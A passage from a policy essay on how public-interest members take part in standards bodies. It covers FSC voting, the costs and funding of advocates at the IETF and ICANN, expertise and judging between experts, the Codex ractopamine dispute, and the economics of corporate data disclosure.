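| 54: firms advertising a certificate must handle some certified wood | 93% for | 26% for | 69% | Failed |
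| 5: review of culture at FSC headquarters | Majority for | 29% for | 52% | Failed |
| 34: new grounds for expelling members | Majority against | 73% for | No figure given | Failed |

Motion 30 is nearly the same as the invented example above. Motion 54 also cleared two thirds overall and lost in the economic chamber. The defeat of Motion 5 was only partly an industry veto, although Earthsight calls it one too. If the chambers voted in equal strength, an overall figure of 52 per cent means the other two chambers averaged about 63 or 64 per cent. The motion would then have needed roughly 73 per cent of the economic chamber to reach two thirds overall, so a narrow majority there would not have been enough.

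Industry lost the vote on the FSC's Motion 34. Earthsight, which had coordinated an open letter from NGOs criticising the FSC, describes the motion as a way to expel members who had signed the letter. Nearly three quarters of the economic chamber voted in favour, but the environmental and social chambers rejected it.

The five results fit the point about existing rules. The pulp companies could not move the 1994 date until the environmental and social chambers agreed, and the campaign groups needed the economic chamber's agreement to impose tracking, which would have been a new duty.

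### Panama, 2025

Robinson (2025), in *FSC General Assembly 2025*, counts 42 motions at the latest assembly, held in Panama City in October 2025. Of these, 16 passed, 20 failed and 6 never came to a vote. One that passed was a new version of the tracking motion. The British home improvement retailer Kingfisher sponsored both versions, and WWF seconded the second. Ewan Brown of Kingfisher told Holst (2025), in *Be brave, be part of the solution*, that the company had rewritten the text to answer worries about data security, cost and technology. Brown remembers the Bali version falling a few votes short of quorum in the economic chamber, but Earthsight reports a majority against it.

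The supporters gave up a good deal in the rewriting. The Bali motion was for a mandatory system, while the Panama motion calls for an assessment of costs and effects, followed by a roadmap with a target date of 2030. FSC's own description is more cautious, with "possible implementation" by 2030 and a review at the 2028 assembly. A chamber that can block a motion can also get the next one softened. If we counted only passed motions, the Panama motion would look like a full win for the environmental side.

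Indigenous organisations in FSC did less well. They share the social chamber with trade unions and community groups, and Motion 5 of 2025 would have given them their own chamber. *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (FSC, 2025) proposed an exception so that members could submit this motion during the assembly week, when no other new motion was allowed. The motion needed a majority in each of the three existing chambers, and it would presumably have cut each chamber's share of the votes from a third to a quarter. It failed, as did a motion to protect Indigenous peoples living in voluntary isolation.

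Members also rejected Motion 28, on safeguards for the remedy framework. Soeprihanto (2025), writing on behalf of the Indonesian association of forest concession holders in *Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress*, had argued that new requirements would hinder something that already worked. Outsiders cannot tell whether the economic chamber blocked the motion, because FSC's *Motions Outcomes* gives only titles and results, and only members can see the details.

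### Do equal votes make up for unequal resources?

Moog, Spicer and Boehm (2015), in *The Politics of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, credit the FSC with bringing different groups together to write new forestry standards. But they argue that it failed to transform commercial forestry or stem tropical deforestation, because of market forces and the gap in resources between campaign groups and companies. As a result, some campaign groups leave and the label loses legitimacy.

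When critics leave an FSC chamber, it keeps its full third of the votes, but they no longer have a say in how those votes are cast. Earthsight writes that many of the environmental groups that founded the FSC have left, so 90 per cent of the environmental chamber in 2022 meant 90 per cent of the members who had stayed.

The resource gap shows in how motions reach the floor. In an undated report on an earlier assembly, Preferred by Nature, a non-profit that certifies forests, describes the social chamber as the smallest and least well resourced, while the economic chamber had submitted 32 motions, more than half the total. For the Panama assembly, FSC decided the order of debate on policy motions with a survey that counted every member equally, without the chamber weighting. A chamber with more members therefore had more say over which motions came up in time, and the rest lapsed. FSC lists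 six motions that went without a vote, including one on how it handles complaints against companies.

Changing a motion during the week required signatures from ten members of each chamber, all attending in person. Members who are absent can still vote online or appoint a proxy, who may carry the votes of up to five organisations.

Even so, FSC rules have sometimes gone further than many companies wanted. In 2012 the FSC began to require logging companies to obtain free, prior and informed consent from local communities as well as Indigenous peoples. Until then, companies had only had to consult local communities. Members had the power to weaken the new rule, but a motion to review whether it should apply to local communities failed at the 2021–22 assembly.

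Equal voting did less well in Russia. *The politics of scale in global governance* (Tysiachniouk, McDermott and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 people around the FSC's Russian branch and eight international staff and experts, and on observation of meetings about the new national standard. The Russian social chamber, with 17 members against 46 in the economic chamber, won stricter wording on some points. Forums with industry backing then added exceptions, and used outside experts and lawyers to narrow the definition of who had a right to consent. The one Indigenous representative took no active part in the negotiations. Equal votes secured the right to consent, but the side with more staff and legal help had more influence over whom it covered.

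The argument about markets faces a harder test in intact forests, which are large areas without roads or settlements in places such as the Congo Basin, the Amazon and Canada. *FSC GA* (2025), by the tropical timber trade association ATIBT, explains that a 2014 motion led the FSC to require certified companies to set aside 80 per cent of the intact forest in their concessions. Under the double threshold, the motion would also have needed a majority of the economic chamber. That chamber includes retailers, so its majority may have supported a stricter rule than tropical loggers wanted. A division within industry helped the public side here, as it did in the Codex dispute over protein.

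Some loggers in the Congo Basin then gave up certification because, according to ATIBT, they could not make a living under the rule. ATIBT has an obvious interest in saying so, but Joeri Zwerts, a biologist and individual member of the environmental chamber, made a similar case. In Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests*, he said the dispute had threatened the FSC's existence. He argued that governments had already designated these areas for logging, so if a certified company stayed out, an uncertified or illegal one would come in.

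Zwerts's motion in Panama replaced the fixed percentage with guidelines for each landscape, wildlife monitoring, and a duty to act on the results. An individual's vote carries almost no weight under the FSC's formula, but Zwerts had spent six months revising the text with Indigenous peoples, trade unions, governments and WWF, and the motion passed by a wide margin. The environmental chamber could have kept the 80 per cent rule by voting no, but it could not make logging companies stay certified, and a majority of its members voted for the change.

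## Paying and training public members

Zwerts worked for six months on one motion before the FSC's members passed it. Time is the largest burden of taking part in a standards body, and few of the schemes that support public members pay them for it.

### What one advocate costs

The cost of taking part is easiest to estimate for the IETF among the five bodies because it publishes its prices. For its July 2026 meeting in Vienna, the IETF (2026) charged $950 for a week on site if people paid by the start of June, and $270 for a week of remote participation. The proposed rate for the last people to register was $1,300. The IETF holds three such meetings a year, usually on different continents.

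ICANN also holds three international meetings a year, so its travel spending is a fair guide. Its *FY26 Budget* (2025) allows $301,845 for 87 trips by its advisory committee of internet users, or about $3,470 a trip. A separate line for daily expenses and stipends adds roughly $870 for each trip that ICANN funds.

Pay is harder to estimate. According to its *Finance and Planning Update* (2026), ICANN expects to spend $93 million on 407 staff in the year from July 2026, about $228,500 each. Few charities pay that much, so the table also shows the total at an assumed rate of half that amount.

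| Yearly cost of one full-time advocate at the IETF | At half ICANN's average | At ICANN's average |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $114,250 | $228,500 |
| Registration, 3 × $950 | $2,850 | $2,850 |
| Flights and hotels, 3 × $3,470 | $10,410 | $10,410 |
| Daily expenses, 3 × $870 | $2,610 | $2,610 |
| Total | $130,120 | $244,370 |

Fees and travel come to about 12 per cent of the lower total and 6 per cent of the higher one. Even if someone else covered them, the charity would still have to pay a salary. The totals leave out rent, management and the cost of replacing an advocate who quits.

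They also assume that the advocate is already effective. Iwanska warns civil society groups that successful advocacy at the IETF often takes years. If an advocate stays for five years, at a total cost of $650,000 to $1.2 million, and spends the first two mostly learning, each of the three useful years costs about $217,000 to $407,000. That is a large commitment for a charity, though not for a company like Google, which has hundreds of people in W3C groups.

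Technical training shortens the learning period but does not remove it. Dan Sexton has spent his whole career in technology and is chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material online. Yet in *Approaching the IETF* he describes a steep learning curve and having to invest a lot of time and money. At the 2023 Yokohama meeting he hosted a discussion of web filtering, which drew 30 to 40 people. Some objected that the IETF had already had the argument, which he had no way of knowing. He decided not to hold another such meeting without a written draft for the engineers to work on.

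Most public members do this work unpaid. *Influencing the Internet* (Férdeline, 2022), a study for the National Democratic Institute based on 25 interviews, contrasts these volunteers with company representatives whose employers may pay them well to attend. Férdeline recommends stipends, and also five-year grants because decisions rarely fit within the usual 12 to 18 months. He also wants the institutions to cover legal costs for volunteers who act in good faith, since some participants have begun to face lawsuits meant to silence them.

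### Who gets help, and what kind

ICANN gives its user committee staff as well as travel money, which pays for 29 people to attend each meeting. According to ICANN, the committee has 15 members and four liaisons to other parts of the organisation, which leaves ten places for others. ICANN also names six policy staff who organise the committee's calls and meetings and guide its advice through drafting. Six full-time people at ICANN's average cost would come to about $1.37 million a year, more than four times the committee's travel budget, although some of the six may have other duties. Companies give their own representatives this kind of staff support, and it helps a volunteer more than extra travel funding would.

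The non-commercial users' group, which sits on the council that makes domain name policy, started with much less money. *Civil society involvement in ICANN* (Gross, 2011), a history by a participant, cites a 2006 review that put the group's maximum yearly income at $2,850, against $38,000 for the business group. After ICANN's board asked it to broaden its membership, the group grew from 51 members to 202 in about two years, without recruiting help from ICANN.

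The group now has some funded travel but can't always use it. Donkor writes in *NCUC Travel Support*, a message to the group's mailing list, that a place went unused at ICANN's 86th meeting in 2026. When the user committee asked for more flexibility over travel, ICANN (2026) replied that it commits money for flights and hotels early and cannot get it back if someone drops out.

Cheaper help, such as live captions, may do more. The user committee told ICANN that attendance and engagement had risen since ICANN began paying for captions at its meetings, where fluent English speakers have an advantage. ICANN also brings 45 fellows to each meeting, mostly to introduce new people to its work. The non-commercial side asked it to publish how many funded participants keep coming back over several years. ICANN pointed to its existing reports on funded travellers and said it would review the request.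 It also plans to survey 20 years of fellows this financial year. Until it publishes results, outsiders cannot tell how many fellows became effective advocates and how many attended only once.

The IETF spends a similar amount on far more people. It recorded 413 remote fee waivers at its November 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025), 450 in March 2026 (Danyliw, 2026, *IETF Chair & IESG Report*) and 397 in July (IETF, 2026). Together the 1,260 waivers were worth $359,403, or about $285 each, and more than half of the remote participants at each meeting used one. Anyone who can't afford the remote fee may take a waiver, with no limit on numbers and no checks (IETF, *Registration fee waivers*). Waivers for attending in person are scarcer, and the IETF granted 32 of the 59 requested for those three meetings.

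Remote participants can do serious work at the IETF. Its chair, Roman Danyliw, said that almost 40 per cent of its documents had at least one author who had not attended on site in recent memory, according to Digital Watch's *Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy* (2025). But most of these authors could be company engineers whose employers pay for their time, and the figure includes documents whose other authors all met in person. It still shows that an advocate does not have to travel, which saves up to $15,870 a year in the sum above. For those who want to travel, Iwanska points to the Public Interest Technology Group, an informal network of advocates whose fund supports people from underrepresented groups at the IETF, ICANN and elsewhere.

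Codex has its own scheme for governments, the Codex Trust Fund, which the FAO and the WHO set up in 2003, at first mainly to bring officials from poorer countries to meetings. Since 2016 it has paid for longer projects to build up those countries' Codex offices. Consumer groups cannot apply, but they may benefit indirectly, because a well-prepared delegation from a poorer country is the most likely sponsor for their proposals. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, runs a comparable programme that has trained over 300 policymakers in about a decade, according to Digital Watch.

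The W3C supports public members only through lower fees. US charities have long paid around $8,000 a year for membership, roughly a tenth of the top corporate rate, and invited experts pay nothing. Neither arrangement pays participants for their time. Invited experts also need the approval of the group's chair, which may be hard to get if they plan to criticise the chair's draft.

The European standards system comes closest to paying for public advocates. Under a 2012 EU regulation, the European Commission can fund organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses in the bodies that write European standards. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has a small permanent office in Brussels and sends experts, many of them volunteers, to technical committees. The regulation requires it to be independent of industry and to have a mandate from national consumer groups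 in at least two thirds of member states. Like observers at Codex, ANEC can speak in committees but cannot vote, and public money helps pay for staff to support this work.

### Depending on whoever pays

Salaried advocates have to worry about who pays them, but volunteers also depend on money from somewhere, either savings or wages from another employer. Comparing these sources of money is more useful than comparing paid advocates with volunteers.

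Most of ICANN's income comes from registries, which currently pay it 25.8 cents per domain name transaction, and registrars, which pay 20 cents. The companies that ICANN regulates therefore ultimately pay for the user committee's travel. But their contracts fix the rate, so a registrar that dislikes the committee's advice cannot cut the committee's budget. ICANN's staff and board can cut it, and the committee has to ask them for support every year while also criticizing them. In its comments on the latest budget, the committee asked for more flexible travel and more recognition for volunteers. It also urged ICANN to spend enough on enforcing its contracts with registries and registrars, so it was willing to raise a subject that the companies funding it might dislike. This is only mild evidence of independence, because trademark owners were asking about enforcement too.

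Help with drafting carries a subtler risk than money does. Gross complains that ICANN's staff and paid consultants drafted most policy documents and settled many questions before volunteers saw them. In 2009 non-commercial groups spent a year writing a charter for their own part of ICANN, then faced a rival version written by the staff. Gross was on the losing side of several of these fights, but the problem can arise without bad faith, because a volunteer with an hour to spare will usually amend an existing draft rather than write a new one.

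ANEC depends on the Commission rather than industry for funding, but the Commission also requests many of the standards ANEC comments on. Foundations have no such stake, but their short grants push advocates towards results they can report within a year. Industry sponsorship is the hardest to defend, and Boatwright and colleagues had good reason to count consumer groups as industry observers if they accept it.

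The IETF's waivers leave the payer almost no room for favouritism. *Open Participation Principle* (Kühlewind, 2023), an IETF draft, proposed that free participants should have the same functions as paying ones and that nobody should be able to identify them. The drawback is that nobody can say how many of the 1,260 waivers went to public members rather than to students or engineers between jobs. A body that pays salaries has to know whom it employs, so it could not work this way. It could still fix the money several years in advance and let someone other than its own staff choose the recipients.

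### How much skill is enough

The cost of an advocate depends heavily on how much they have to know. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists of science, distinguish two kinds of expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) and *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Someone with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, such as running a clinical trial or designing a protocol. Someone with interactional expertise can't do that work but can discuss it competently with the people who do, follow their disagreements and ask questions they find worth answering.

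Collins tested this on himself. He had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, though he could not have built a detector. In 2006 he and one of those physicists answered the same set of questions, and nine researchers in the field read both sets of answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not tell which answers were the physicist's, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

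Collins and Evans say that people acquire interactional expertise by spending time with practitioners. Someone who only reads the published papers will not know which ones practitioners have quietly stopped believing. Something similar happened to Sexton, who had technical knowledge but did not know the IETF's earlier arguments about filtering. Training courses and glossaries are therefore only a start, because advocates also learn through years of attendance, which is what makes them expensive.

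Interactional expertise is probably the right target for most public members. It would have let a consumer delegate in Bonn question the dairy federation's conversion factor without being able to run the laboratory test. Public members also often have contributory expertise in another field. Danyliw described how engineers working on ways to detect unwanted location trackers thought they understood the threat until specialists in partner violence changed their starting point. Those specialists knew more than anyone else in the discussion about how abusers behave.

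Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, objected to the whole scheme in 2003. She argued that sorting people by expertise assumes the question is technical, when deciding what to ask is itself political. Her objection is strong in cases like the Codex dispute over cross-promotion, where the parties argued about the committee's mandate as much as about evidence. A public member who accepts the experts' framing in order to sound competent may concede the main point. But someone who can't follow the discussion may not notice when the framing changes, so Jasanoff's worry is also a reason to train people.

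The best-known example of outsiders who learned enough is the American AIDS activists described in Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996). In the late 1980s, people with AIDS could often get experimental drugs only by joining a trial. The trials gave some of them placebos and barred many from taking other medicines, including drugs that prevented a deadly pneumonia. Activists from groups such as ACT UP set out to learn how trials worked. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter with no scientific training, listed the words he did not understand and turned the list into a glossary for other members. The activists typically started with the design of one trial, then learned about the drug and the biology behind it.

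They then argued that strict rules were producing unreliable data, because participants were already sharing pills and having them analysed to find out who had the placebo. They said that trials would keep more people in, and show how a drug worked in ordinary practice, if they admitted a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines. Some statisticians had been saying similar things for years. By the early 1990s, activists had seats on the committees of the government's AIDS trials network, researchers had loosened many entry rules, and patients who could not join a trial could still get some drugs.

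Epstein also records that the activists who had learned the science grew apart from those who hadn't, and in 1992 many of the former left ACT UP in New York to found a separate group. Some of the activists who had learned the science had earlier pressed for faster drug approval, but in 1994 they argued against approving a new drug quickly because they wanted better evidence that it worked. Other activists accused them of betraying patients. Training public members is likely to lead some of them to disagree with the people who sent them.

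Standards bodies should be careful about copying this success. Many of the activists were well educated and well connected, and they were fighting for their lives, so they put in more hours than any grant would have paid for. Researchers also needed their cooperation, because a trial fails without willing patients. Most public members at Codex or ICANN could leave without stopping the work.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

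Even well-trained public members will face disputes they cannot settle on the technical merits. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two experts contradict each other: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and whether other experts agree with them. All five get weaker, by different amounts, when most of the experts work for the industry.

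A novice cannot check an expert's technical premises, but Goldman suggests watching how each side answers the other. If one expert keeps rebutting objections and the other keeps ignoring them, the first is more likely to know the subject. This test suits someone with interactional expertise, who can tell a real answer from a change of topic. But a prepared answer looks much like a good one. A company with ten specialists will have a reply to every objection, while a consumer group's only scientist may not respond because she has not had time to read the file.

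Agreement among experts is much weaker evidence when they have not judged the claim independently. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to endorse a claim when it is true as when it is false. One endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by three, and a second, independent endorsement raises the multiple to nine. But if the second expert would have endorsed whatever the first one did, the multiple stays at three. Goldman argues that the number of experts who agree matters only to the extent that they have judged for themselves. Twenty engineers who share an employer and a set of test results may therefore provide little more evidence than one of them. The same applies to experts on the public side. The ESPGHAN researchers came from 14 countries but published one agreed text, so they should count as more than one expert but far fewer than 14.

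Credentials, which for Goldman include other experts' opinions of a person's competence, help to exclude people who don't know the subject. They don't help to choose between the two sides when industry hires the best-qualified people, and the colleagues who vouch for those people often work in the same industry. Credentials are evidence of ability but provide little evidence of whether someone is candid.

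Goldman's test of interests works best when only one of two experts stands to gain. Where nearly everyone has a stake, it lowers confidence in all of them without showing who is right. A public member can then learn more from experts who speak against their own side's interest, or from companies whose interests conflict. When manufacturers split over protein at Codex, each side had a reason to expose the weak points in the other's case.

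Track records are the best way for a novice to judge experts, because a novice can check some predictions without understanding how an expert made them. Goldman's example is an eclipse, which few people can predict but anyone can check by looking up on the day. A public member can likewise ask each expert for a dated prediction. If a formula maker says that nobody can produce a stable product within a proposed limit, other people can buy tins two years after the limit takes effect and measure them. But committees often drop a limit because of such a warning, and then nobody finds out whether the warning was right. And if a prediction concerns something that outsiders cannot buy and test, the company may be the only one that knows the result.

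## Getting evidence that companies hold

A standards body that wants to check a company's technical claims usually needs the company's own studies. Codex has collected such studies for decades because its limits for food additives and veterinary drugs depend mostly on sponsor data (studies that a product's maker ran or paid for). The record for the drug ractopamine shows how Codex turns those studies into a limit and what happens when governments stop trusting the result.

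### From a company's file to a limit

Scientists on the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) assess the risk from a substance, and governments meeting in Codex then decide what limit to set. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* set out this division, partly to protect the science and partly to reduce conflicts of interest. The scientists meet without the observers who speak in Codex committees.

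The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) starts with a public call for data. In June 2026 it asked for studies on PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals that contaminate food. WHO's *Food Contaminants* (2026) invites governments, organisations and individuals to send published or unpublished work, including results for individual animals, and warns that summaries alone are not enough. JECFA keeps unpublished studies confidential and publishes only summaries, so only its experts see all the evidence.

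The experts look for the highest dose that had no effect in a study. They divide it by a safety factor to allow for people more sensitive than those in the study and for weaknesses in the study. The result is the acceptable daily intake (ADI), the amount per kilogram of body weight that a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk. They then propose a maximum residue limit (MRL) for each food, the highest concentration of the drug allowed in that food, and check that someone who eats a lot of it stays within the ADI.

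JECFA set an acceptable daily intake for ractopamine in 2004. Farmers in the United States and some other countries add the drug to feed in the last weeks before slaughter because it makes pigs and cattle leaner. It acts on the same receptors as adrenaline, so the main worry was its effect on the human heart. In a study of human volunteers, a dose of 5 milligrams had no apparent effect. For a man of 75 kilograms, that is 67 micrograms per kilogram. JECFA divided this by 50, which is a factor of 10 for differences between people multiplied by a factor of 5 for sensitive individuals and the small size of the study. It rounded the result from 1.34 down to 1 microgram per kilogram, so a person weighing 60 kilograms could eat 60 micrograms a day.

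The table applies JECFA's proposed limits to its standard daily helping of meat and offal, which is deliberately large.

| Tissue | Daily helping | Proposed limit (micrograms per kg) | Ractopamine eaten (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 300 g | 10 | 3.0 |
| Liver | 100 g | 40 | 4.0 |
| Kidney | 50 g | 90 | 4.5 |
| Fat | 50 g | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 500 g | | 12.0 |

The limits count only unchanged ractopamine, but animals turn much of the drug into other compounds. Including those compounds raises the daily total from 12 micrograms to about 50, or five sixths of the 60-microgram allowance, according to FAO (2010). In 2006 JECFA repeated the calculation with typical residues instead of the maximum and got 9 micrograms.

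### Six volunteers

The human study came from the drug's producer, Elanco. JECFA relied on it because the no-effect doses in the animal studies varied so widely. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU, got the original reports from the company and examined them in *Safety evaluation of ractopamine* (2009).

Six healthy men aged 19 to 26 each took a placebo and five doses of ractopamine, from 5 to 40 milligrams, with 48 hours between doses. The trial was open-label, meaning that the men and the staff knew which dose each man was getting. The men's heart rates rose by about 20 beats a minute at 15 milligrams and about 50 beats a minute at 40 milligrams. One man left before the largest dose because he felt his heart racing and pounding. At 5 milligrams nobody reported symptoms, and the company reported no apparent response.

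EFSA answered that finding no response in six people means little. It calculated that the trial had less than a 20 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent change in the volume of blood the heart pumps. The company would have needed about 60 people for the usual 80 per cent chance. It had designed the trial as a preliminary one, meant to choose doses for a larger, blinded study. Its analysts also took the reading one hour after each dose as the maximum effect, although EFSA's table shows heart rate peaking at six or seven hours in five of the six men. The volunteers were young and healthy, whereas 10 to 15 per cent of the population has cardiovascular disease.

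These flaws could have changed the limits. EFSA mentioned an alternative no-effect dose of 35 micrograms per kilogram, the bottom of the statistical range for one of the heart measurements. With the same safety factor of 50, a 60-kilogram person's allowance falls to 42 micrograms. That is less than the 50 in JECFA's calculation for a heavy meat-eater, so JECFA would have had to propose lower limits. Another method could not rule out an effect at any dose above zero. EFSA declined to cover the uncertainty with a bigger safety factor, which it thought would be more or less arbitrary, and concluded that the study could not support an ADI.

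None of this shows that ractopamine residues have harmed anyone, and EFSA agreed with JECFA that the drug was unlikely to cause cancer. JECFA's secretariat replied that it had also weighed studies in monkeys, which supported the same ADI. Monkeys that ate 125 micrograms per kilogram daily for a year, 125 times the ADI, showed no effect. EFSA suspected that repeated dosing had made the animals less sensitive to the drug, which could hide the effect of a single meal. Other monkeys had responded to a single dose of 35 micrograms per kilogram, although the researchers gave it by infusion, not in food. The scientific disagreement is largely about whether the one-year results or the single-dose results better predict how a person would respond to eating a pork chop.

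In 2011 a JECFA official told the Codex Commission that EFSA had worked from JECFA's published evaluation and not from the raw data, according to the meeting record reprinted in University of Reading (2011). EFSA did limit itself to reviewing JECFA's assessment, but it listed the company's original reports in its opinion and reanalysed the volunteers' individual responses. Most delegates could not check the official's claim because the reports were not public.

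### Evidence from a government with a stake

The company's file had another gap. In 2009 China told Codex that its people eat pigs' lungs, stomachs and intestines, none of which appear in JECFA's standard helping. Three Chinese laboratories, in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing, had fed ractopamine to 105 pigs for 30 days and measured how much of the drug remained. In Wuhan, the lungs held more of it than the liver or kidneys, and the laboratory could still detect it in them nine days after the last dose.

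JECFA had neither the time nor the money for a regular meeting, so five experts reviewed the studies electronically between January and May 2010. They kept the limits. According to the summary on the website of the bookseller Schweitzer Online, intake stayed within the ADI when the experts replaced liver and kidney with other organs, except when they used lung. They added that nobody had good figures on how much lung people eat. In 2011 the JECFA official was more reassuring and told the Commission that lung usually replaces other meat in a meal and that the residues did not indicate a health concern.

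The Chinese figures also need careful interpretation. The laboratories released the drug from its bound forms before measuring it, so their results include ractopamine that the Codex limits do not count. China also had the interests of its own pig farmers to consider. But the earlier studies had not covered lung, and China, which had a reason to study it, filled that gap.

### Sixty-nine votes to 67

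The EU had opposed the limits since 2007, at first because a 1996 EU law banned using drugs of this type to make animals grow faster. The Codex committee on veterinary drugs noted that this was not a scientific argument and sent the limits to the Codex Commission. The European Commission then asked EFSA whether there were "any scientific grounds for concern". After another deadlock in 2010, the chair of the Codex Commission convened eleven governments and two observers, one from the animal drug industry and one from Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, but they did not reach agreement either. *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012) reports that in July 2011 governments voted 68 to 59 against putting the limits to a vote that year.

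A year later in Rome, Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) reports that members voted 92 to 41 for secret ballots, 68 to 64 to vote on adoption, and 69 to 67 to adopt. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) adds that seven members abstained. If one government had switched sides, the last vote would have been a tie. The secret ballot may have protected small countries from trade pressure, but it also kept consumer groups from finding out how their own governments had voted.

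All About Feed's *AFIA comments recent ractopamine developments* (2012) reported the American feed industry association's view that science had prevailed. There is a good case for that view. JECFA had examined ractopamine in 2004, 2006 and 2010 and reached the same conclusion each time. The American Institute in Taiwan, which represents the US government there, pointed out in *EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex* that the EU had banned the whole class of drugs three years before American regulators first approved ractopamine. The ban was partly a response to farmers' illegal use of other drugs in the class, and the EU had reached its conclusion before it had any assessment of ractopamine. Supporters also argued that many countries base their food law on Codex standards and would suffer if governments could set JECFA's findings aside for other reasons. No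 country had to let its own farmers use ractopamine.

The opposing case is that the vote settled a question of values as if it were a scientific one. When the evidence comes from six young men, whether a safety factor of 50 is large enough depends on how much risk people will accept, and for whose benefit. No experiment can determine that. Under its own principles, the Codex Alimentarius Commission should not write a standard when there is evidence of a health risk but the data are insufficient, yet someone still has to judge what is sufficient. JECFA made that judgement when it set the acceptable daily intake, and governments then treated it as a scientific finding. Governments also disagreed about whether farmers should give drugs to healthy animals at all.

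EFSA's criticism of the trial was sound, but a trial with 600 volunteers would probably not have changed the EU's vote. The Council of the European Union (2012) kept the ban and said that its policy also reflected concerns about animal health and welfare. Codex principles adopted in 1995 gave the EU a reason to base its objection on safety. Under them, a government that accepts the health assessment but objects on other grounds may decline to apply a standard, but should not necessarily prevent its adoption, so an objection about safety had a better chance of stopping the limits.

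At the same 2012 meeting, the EU tried to raise the value question before the scientific review began. It opposed putting a related drug, zilpaterol, on JECFA's list for review, arguing that the work would be wasted because the EU would block any limit. The United States replied that nobody should prejudge a substance before scientists had assessed it, and the Commission put zilpaterol on the list. Governments would therefore pay for another assessment without first discussing whether any result could change their minds.

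Alemanno and Capodieci expected the narrow vote to weaken the standard's legitimacy but also to make it easier for the United States to challenge bans at the World Trade Organization. They doubted that a standard adopted so narrowly should have as much weight there as one adopted by consensus.

### When silence counts against a company

JECFA cannot compel a company to send a study, but a company may have good reason to send one anyway. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts described conditions that create such a reason in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, an interested party can withhold facts but cannot forge them, and the judge knows what the party wants and what sort of facts it holds. If the judge assumes the worst about anything the party leaves out, the party ends up disclosing everything.

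Suppose a company has tested a drug and found its highest safe dose, which is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30 or 40 units. The company wants the highest limit it can get, and the committee sets the limit at its best estimate of the safe dose. If the company reports nothing, a trusting committee assumes the average, 25, so a company that found 10 or 20 keeps quiet. A sceptical committee reasons that a company that found 40 would have reported it. The average of the remaining results is 20, so a company that found 30 would do better to report it too. That lowers the average to 15, which gives a company that found 20 a reason to report it as well. The committee can then conclude that a silent company found 10, so no company gains by withholding its result.

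This reasoning fails when the committee cannot tell whether a company has a result to disclose, a situation the accounting scholar Ronald Dye had analysed a year earlier. Suppose that half of companies never ran the test. Out of eight companies, four then have no result, and the other four found 10, 20, 30 and 40, the four possible results. The companies that found 30 and 40 disclose. The committee hears nothing from the other six, and its best estimate for each of them is (4 × 25 + 10 + 20) ÷ 6, or about 21.7. The company that found 10 therefore gets a limit more than twice its safe dose, even though the committee reasoned correctly.

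The evidence on ractopamine has a gap of this sort. The six-man trial was meant to prepare for a larger one, but JECFA and EFSA both treated the small trial as the pivotal human evidence. Perhaps the company never ran the larger trial because regulators had accepted the small one. If a committee cannot find out why the larger trial is missing, it has no firm basis for holding its absence against the company.

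A list of studies made before their results are known would help public members notice when a company withholds one. Since March 2021, EU law has required companies and laboratories to notify EFSA of studies they commission to support an application. If a company leaves a notified study out of its application without a good reason, EFSA treats the application as invalid. JECFA's call for data on PFAS has no similar requirement.

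Scepticism also has to put companies that don't supply data at a disadvantage, and JECFA sometimes achieves this. At its June 2026 meeting, described in JECFA's *Summary and Conclusions* (2026), it lacked a study of whether the sweetener NHDC affects the fertility of treated animals' offspring. It set a temporary acceptable daily intake (ADI) using a safety factor of 200 instead of the common 100, and the resulting lower limit gives the manufacturer a reason to supply the study. JECFA was gentler with sorbitan esters, a group of emulsifiers. It had seen signs that one of them might damage chromosomes, and it lacked further data that EFSA held, but it replaced the old ADI of 25 milligrams per kilogram with a temporary one of the same size.

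Assuming the worst about a company that withholds data works only when the company is asking for something, such as approval. Nobody needs JECFA's approval to have pollutants such as PFAS in food, so a company with damaging results gains nothing by sending them. If too few data arrive, Codex may set no limit, which suits the company.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties can help a less informed decision-maker if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The Chinese lung studies are an example. Consumer groups can seldom produce the opposing evidence themselves because few have laboratories. They may do better to find out which government or rival company would benefit from running the missing test.

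### Too much evidence

Milgrom and Roberts also assumed that the judge can take in whatever the parties disclose. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the American law professor Wendy Wagner described what happens when the parties disclose too much. US agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if an agency ignored an important one. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to raise as many points in as much detail as they can, and they face no penalty for excess. Wagner calls the result information capture. The agency spends its time answering the commenters with the most resources, and public interest groups drop out because they cannot keep up.

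She and two colleagues, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, looked for this in 90 US rules on toxic air pollution. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011) they found that the agency averaged 84 informal contacts with industry on each rule before it published a proposal, and fewer than one with public interest groups. Most public groups first saw a draft after these contacts had taken place. The count does not prove that industry got its way, for the same reasons that a count of delegates does not.

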